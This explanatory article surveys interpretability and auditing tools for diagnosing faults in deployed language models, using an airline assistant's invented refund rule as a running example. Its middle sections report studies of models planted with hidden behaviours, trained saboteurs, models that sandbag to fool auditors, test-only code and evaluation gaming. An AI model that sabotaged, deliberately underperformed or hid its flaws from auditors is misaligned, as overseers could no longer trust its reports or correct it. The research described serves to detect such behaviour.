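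Text completion, in which the model continues plain text instead of answering in a chat, leads largely because of how the researchers planted the faults. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two document-trained groups. Since the four groups are equally large, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault can easily produce another one. The rewards that led ChatGPT to mention goblins didn't involve such documents.

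The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One set of models argued against regulating AI. In the version where the SAE helped, agents with only chat noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts. Agents with the SAE noticed it in 8, those with the activation oracle in 14, and those with either of two methods that needed no activations in 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped agents find this behaviour. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and with this clue agents succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

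### Useful evidence that leads nowhere

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They gave each tool's output to a second model that knew the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output contained evidence of it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator agent. They call this discrepancy the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Other tools led agents away from what they would have found by themselves. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat hardly ever raised. Models steered towards honesty often reported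 faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those faults too.

An agent may look at the right evidence without recognizing what it means. When agents audited a model that wrote code only to pass the listed tests, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. The clue is obvious to someone who knows the answer, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the programs worked on other inputs.

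The airline's engineers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose latents for shops and time limits are active when their assistant discusses refunds. An engineer who already knows about the invented 90-day rule will suspect it came from retail return policies, but one who doesn't may see nothing odd about those latents in a text about refunds. When researchers demonstrate a tool on a fault they planted themselves, the tool therefore looks more useful than it may be to an investigator who doesn't know what the fault is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow this gap.

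### Asking about activations in plain language

An activation oracle would spare the engineer from interpreting latents. It is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to accept activations from another model together with a written question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add one outside activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

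h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a similar influence. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the activations. Training a model with 8 billion weights took ten hours on one H100 chip.

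Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test with hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. Auditors could ask it a question instead of designing a procedure for each task, as the older methods required.

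However, an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer, and because it wasn't trained to express doubt, it often answers confidently when it is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simple prompting detected hallucinations well, so an airline would have little reason to use an oracle to detect the invented refund rule.

Activation oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked an oracle 77 questions about a model's reasoning on maths, physics and logic problems, and a second model classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. Oracles also make up details when asked for specifics. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that many apparent successes come from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the words near the activation and answers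 from those, as anyone with the text could do without the activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) tried to reduce these problems with better training questions. They had another model split a piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. This and three smaller changes raised the oracle's score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores zero. The oracle was much less vague but still often invented details.

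They also found that one earlier criticism was too harsh. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in sycophantic cases than in others (AUROC 0.83), so a better threshold would have made it useful.

Asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers filters out many made-up ones. In Bauer and colleagues' test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight responses agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions had one. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because an oracle may reconstruct the same misleading text each time.

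Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a successor to these oracles. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second has to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

activation h → description → rebuilt activation ĥ

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models together to make ĥ as close to h as possible. An SAE also reconstructs h, but from a list of latents instead of sentences. The training needs no human-written answers, because a description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse. But it doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true, since the second model may ignore an invented detail or learn to use it as a code. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues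 found that agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the training data, an advance on the earlier game, where searching the data had been so important.

### Audits before a release

Anthropic also audits the models it plans to release. For Claude Opus 4, an automated agent held hundreds of test conversations in parallel and found behaviours that the company then described in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. Anthropic reports that the same agent found seven out of ten planted flaws in a test, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to confirm them.

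This agent studied only behaviour. Orgad and colleagues list an analysis of activations in a safety audit of Claude as one of the cases where interpretability led to a precise and tested action. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model's perfect test score was partly an effect of the test, so analysing activations can matter for a release decision.

Anthropic ran a blind test of whether its audits would catch a model that sabotages the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to classify the models. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs. He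 said he would try hard to block their broad release.

The automated report alone exposed only one of the three. For the other two, summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report and average scores. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The harmless models in this test also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages harder to tell apart.

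Audits are much harder when someone is trying to hide the flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A team trying to fool the auditors prepared five models, two of them sandbagging. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly using conversations, prompts and linear probes. When they could also train the models, they got two right, still fewer than guessing would get on average. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

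Removing the fault was easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of every sandbagging model by training it on a single correct answer from the test. The same training improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been. A developer who only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities could train every model this way without identifying which ones are sandbagging.

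### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Tests on planted flaws may overstate how well interpretability tools find natural ones. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A natural flaw arises during training that changes thousands of other things at the same time, so its traces may be much more spread out.

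Researchers can reduce this problem by diluting the training data. In two of the three secret-keeping tests that Karvonen and colleagues used, 90% of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and the oracle still recovered some of the secrets. These models still differ from the original in only a few respects, however, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that real training produces richer changes.

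In other ways, planted flaws are harder to find. Any user could see ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, and nobody had trained it to deny the habit, whereas the AuditBench models were trained not to admit their flaws. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning. Their models had learned the behaviour directly and didn't need to reason about it. But a model that sandbags for its own reasons might also adapt to resist the auditors, and a single training example might not be enough to restore its performance.

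The spread of results within AuditBench suggests that the absolute success rates mean little. Averaged over all tools, agents found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is most like a natural fault. Comparisons between tools would be more useful if they held in every group, but the internal tools improved results on one group and worsened them on others. The scoring also ignores natural faults. Llama had some quirks before any were planted, and agents got no credit for reporting them.

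An airline could still run a small test of its own. Its engineers could train a copy of the assistant to misstate a baggage rule in some conversations, then ask colleagues who don't know which rule was changed to find the fault with the company's usual tests and probes. Success wouldn't prove that they would also catch an invented refund rule, but if they missed the planted fault, the airline would have a good reason not to rely on those tools.

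## Tools a team can use, and the access they need

The tools a team can use depend mainly on its access to the model. A team that rents a model through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers, can only test the model's behaviour. A team that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can also read and change its activations. A team that trained the model itself can also search its training data and rewards.

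### With an API only

API access is enough for the first steps of debugging. Engineers can send the same question many times, vary its wording and search the logs for the conditions under which the fault appears. Repetition matters because a model that invents a rule one time in five will pass a single test 80% of the time. If a fault has probability p, the chance that n independent answers all miss it is

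(1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing this fault at least once, the engineers need 14 answers. For a fault that occurs once in 100 answers, they need 299.

A team can supplement its own questions with public test sets. The diagnostic toolkit in Beekman's master's thesis, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), includes several. One, XSTest, checks whether a model refuses harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Another, HolisticBias, puts different identity terms into the same sentence. An airline could similarly vary the destination or the customer's name in a refund question and check that the answer stays the same.

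Some APIs also return token probabilities, so engineers can measure how likely "90" is at the point where the model names a deadline. Beekman's toolkit includes SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to such a number. It approximates Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose the probability of "90" is 2% for a neutral message, 2% with only the airline's name, 20% with only the word "refund" and 30% with both. Then

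value of "refund" = ½ × [(20 − 2) + (30 − 2)] = 23 points

value of the name = ½ × [(2 − 2) + (30 − 20)] = 5 points

Together, the SHAP values account for the full rise of 28 points. A prompt with twenty parts has over a million combinations of those parts, so SHAP only approximates the values. Beekman treats such scores as clues to what caused an answer, not as proof.

### With open weights

To read activations, engineers need a library that gives them access to the model's computation while it runs. TransformerLens lets users save, edit, remove or replace any activation. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced support for 9,000 models across 48 architectures. Earlier versions rewrote each architecture inside the library, so support for new models came late and the copies could differ from the originals. The new version wraps the original code from Hugging Face, a site where developers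 share models.

Engineers who follow an older tutorial may get different numbers because the old loader adjusted some weights by default, while the new one does so only if the user turns on a compatibility mode. At its release, the new loader also lacked the old options for spreading a model over several GPUs.

NDIF's *nnsight*, now at version 0.8.4, works with any PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary Python that reads or overwrites a layer's output, and nnsight runs it when the model reaches that layer. Implementing a logit lens this way takes only a few lines of code.

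The same code can run remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes how users share both the GPUs and the models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, which few teams could host themselves. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for research, so the service suits an experiment better than a live customer assistant.

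For a live assistant, speed matters more. *vLLM-Lens* is a plug-in for vLLM, a program that runs models efficiently for many users at once. Its developers had a 30-billion-parameter model write 1,000 answers while they recorded one layer. The plug-in was about 45 times faster than TransformerLens and 11 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3, and only about 20% slower than vLLM alone. They ran this test on the cluster they had optimised the plug-in for. They also found that a newer version of nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU.

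Probing very large models is now fast with enough hardware. *vLLM-Lens* reports applying three lie-detection probes to 371 examples in about two minutes for Gemma 3 27B on two H100 chips, and in under four and a half minutes for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on sixteen. The plug-in reads and changes only the residual stream, so an engineer who wants to study individual attention heads needs one of the other libraries.

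*vLLM-Lens* has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* and Ecosyste.ms list the same licence for TransformerLens and nnsight. SourcePulse and Ecosyste.ms are third-party directories, so a company should check the licence file of the version it installs. The model's weights have a separate licence.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders take far more work to train than probes, so it helps to choose a model that already has them. Google's Gemma Scope covers Gemma models, Neuronpedia lists a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the *circuit-tracer* library builds attribution graphs for models with transcoders. A dictionary describes activations at one point in one model and may become less accurate after fine-tuning.

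*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 200 papers by how they locate a behaviour and how they change it. An engineer can use the survey to find a method for a particular problem, but a method's inclusion doesn't show that it works better than a prompt.

### With the training data and rewards

A team with access to training can look for the source of a fault, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's goblins. Influence functions can also help clean data. Orgad and colleagues cite Koh and Liang (2017), who used them to find mislabelled examples, and Agia and colleagues (2025), who removed harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data. Trained on 33% of the original data, the robot matched or beat the best previous performance.

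An airline that fine-tunes a model can see its own fine-tuning examples, even if it can't see the original training data. It should search those examples for "90 days" before trying influence functions.

The table compares the main options. The skill ratings are rough.

| Tool | Question it can answer | Access | Labelled examples | Computing cost | Skill | Strongest evidence of practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
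| Repeated tests and log counts | When does the fault occur, and how often? | API | An expected answer for each question | One model run per answer | Low | OpenAI linked ChatGPT's goblins to one personality |
| Prompt and retrieval changes | Does the right information prevent it? | API | The same test set | Longer prompts | Low | OpenAI's instruction against goblins in Codex |
| Probe | Does this answer resemble known failures? | Activations | Hundreds to thousands | Tiny compared with the model's | Moderate | Google's probes in Gemini |
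| Steering vector | Does this direction affect the behaviour? | Activations | Two contrasting sets | Small | Moderate | Anthropic's check of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for test awareness |
| Sparse autoencoder | What do the failures have in common? | Activations and a dictionary | Few or none | Small with a ready-made dictionary | High | Research on misaligned copies of GPT-4o |
| Attribution graph | Which steps led to this token? | Activations and transcoders | None | Large if transcoders need training | High | Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku |
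| Data and reward audit | What in training taught this? | Training data and rewards | A searchable word or a grader | Small for word counts | Moderate | OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins |
| Influence functions | Which examples made this answer likelier? | Weights and training data | One bad answer, ideally with a good one | A gradient per training example | High | Research on language models and robots |

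### Working through the invented refund rule

To reproduce the invented 90-day rule, the engineers copy the conversation from the logs, along with the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents and the sampling settings. They run the conversation 50 times and get the invented rule ten times. Then they paste the correct policy page into the prompt and run it again. If the rule disappears, the search system probably failed to supply the page, and they can debug that system like any other program. If the rule remains, the model is misreading or ignoring the page.

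Before they change anything, the engineers write a test set of perhaps 200 questions. Some ask about the deadline directly, while others require the assistant to apply it ("I flew three weeks ago"). Some concern vouchers, and some have no answer in the policy. The engineers set aside a quarter of the questions and don't look at them while working on the fix. They also write regression tests for things the assistant already does well, including answering harmless questions rather than refusing them. If another model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

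The engineers then try clearer instructions and better retrieval. Suppose wrong answers fall from 60 in 1,000 to none. If n independent answers contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.3% here. An assistant that answers 10,000 refund questions a month could still get up to 30 wrong. The real number could be higher, because customers ask questions that aren't in the test set. If staff approve every refund anyway, the airline can probably stop here.

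If 30 false promises a month are too many, the airline needs a monitor. A simple program could check each answer and flag any number of days that isn't on the policy page. It would catch "90 days" unless the page allows 90 days for something else, but it would miss invented rules that contain no number.

This is the first step where the model's internals may help. A probe is worth building if it catches errors that the simple program and an ordinary text classifier miss. Training it requires examples of invented answers, but the improved assistant produces very few. The engineers can collect more with the old prompt, as long as they also use that prompt to collect the correct examples. Otherwise, the probe may learn to recognise the prompt instead of the error.

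Suppose the probe catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 2% of correct ones. If 30 of 10,000 answers are wrong, it flags 24 of them along with 199 correct answers. Staff could review these 223 answers before they go out by email, but customers in a live chat can't wait that long. In a chat, the assistant could quote the policy page instead of giving a flagged answer.

If the model still misreads the page, the engineers can fine-tune it on corrected conversations mixed with ordinary ones, then rerun both test sets with the model writing complete answers. Suppose 12 regression tests that used to pass now fail, and five that used to fail now pass. If each change were equally likely to be good or bad, at least 12 of the 17 would be bad about 7% of the time. This could be bad luck, but the engineers should still read the 12 failures, which may have a common cause. They also need to retest the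 probe, because fine-tuning changes the activations it takes as input.

Latents and attribution graphs are worth trying if the fault remains after these steps and nobody has another idea to test. The engineers might compare latents in failing and correct answers, or trace one failing answer with an attribution graph. They need a guess they can test with a new prompt or new training examples. They should agree on a time limit, perhaps two days. If nothing they have found by then would change their next step, they should stop and have staff answer refund questions.

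### What eight practitioners did with a diagnostic toolkit

Beekman watched eight practitioners use the Delft toolkit, which contained thirteen diagnostic methods and seventeen metrics. Each had about 30 minutes to diagnose a model that either summarised or simplified scientific papers. Seven first ran the model without tuning it, to see how it normally behaved. Five described testing a small sample before the full dataset. None judged the model by a single score or example.

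All eight participants came across a method or metric they didn't know, and six needed outside help, such as a chatbot or a definition. Even when they knew what a metric measured, they often didn't know what to do about a bad score. One participant wanted to change the prompt and rerun a single bad example, but the toolkit could only rerun the whole set. Beekman concludes that participants got the most practical value from comparing runs and keeping notes and reports, rather than from sophisticated interpretability methods.

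None of the participants got beyond early exploration, and the study can't show what they would have done with more time. They had no training with the toolkit, and Beekman both designed it and analysed the sessions. Still, the study suggests that adding more methods to a tool won't help much unless the tool also helps people decide what to do next.

### Why few teams use interpretability

Orgad and colleagues name lack of expertise as one barrier to adoption. Engineers need to know the model's internals and specialised libraries, and they have little reason to learn them if a simpler method works. Better explanations may not help, since earlier studies found that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance.

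Researchers also have little incentive to make their methods useful. They can publish a new method without showing an application, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". In other areas of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks. Interpretability has no agreed benchmarks, and many papers don't compare their methods with prompting or fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues cite an analysis by Mosbach and colleagues (2024), who found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and rarely credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

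Simplified experiments are another barrier. Many studies examine how a model predicts a single token, whereas a support assistant writes whole answers. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) said that the field had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, and that the work took a lot of effort. He also gave examples of practical use, including one in which his group removed memorised personal information from a model by finding neurons that promoted the sensitive tokens, reducing that effect and writing the change back into the weights.

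Most interpretability methods require open weights, but many of the most powerful models are proprietary. A smaller open model may not show the same behaviour. *vLLM-Lens* cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5 gamed evaluations and Kimi K2.5 recognised them, but found neither behaviour in smaller models. Faster software makes large open models easier to study, but it doesn't help a team that rents a closed model, because only the provider can run a probe on it.

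*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability*, Orgad and colleagues' companion to their paper (2026), advises researchers to start with a problem instead of a method. Deployment engineers, for example, need explanations of a model's errors in their own application.

### Models built to be interpretable

According to Orgad and colleagues, Rudin (2019) argues that researchers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. If a model computes its answer from a few named quantities, engineers can read the explanation directly from the computation.

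Steerling-8B, whose concept steering did no better than random changes in the medical triage test, is a commercial attempt at this. Such a design may reduce the model's capability, because the model can lose information that the list of concepts leaves out, but the triage test doesn't measure this loss. A fair measurement would compare two models trained on the same data with the same computing power, one with the concept layer and one without.

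A company can also make only part of its system interpretable. Orgad and colleagues cite Prenosil and colleagues (2025), who combined GPT-4 with rule-based expert systems to extract clinical data. Radiologists could check how the system worked and felt confident using it.

The airline could use a language model to read each message and fill in a form with the ticket type, the travel date and the customer's request. An ordinary program would then apply the refund policy and send a prewritten reply. If the program gave the wrong deadline, a programmer could find the line responsible and correct it. But someone would have to write a rule for each kind of request the program handles, and staff would have to answer the rest. The model could also enter the wrong travel date, but an engineer could see that mistake in the form.
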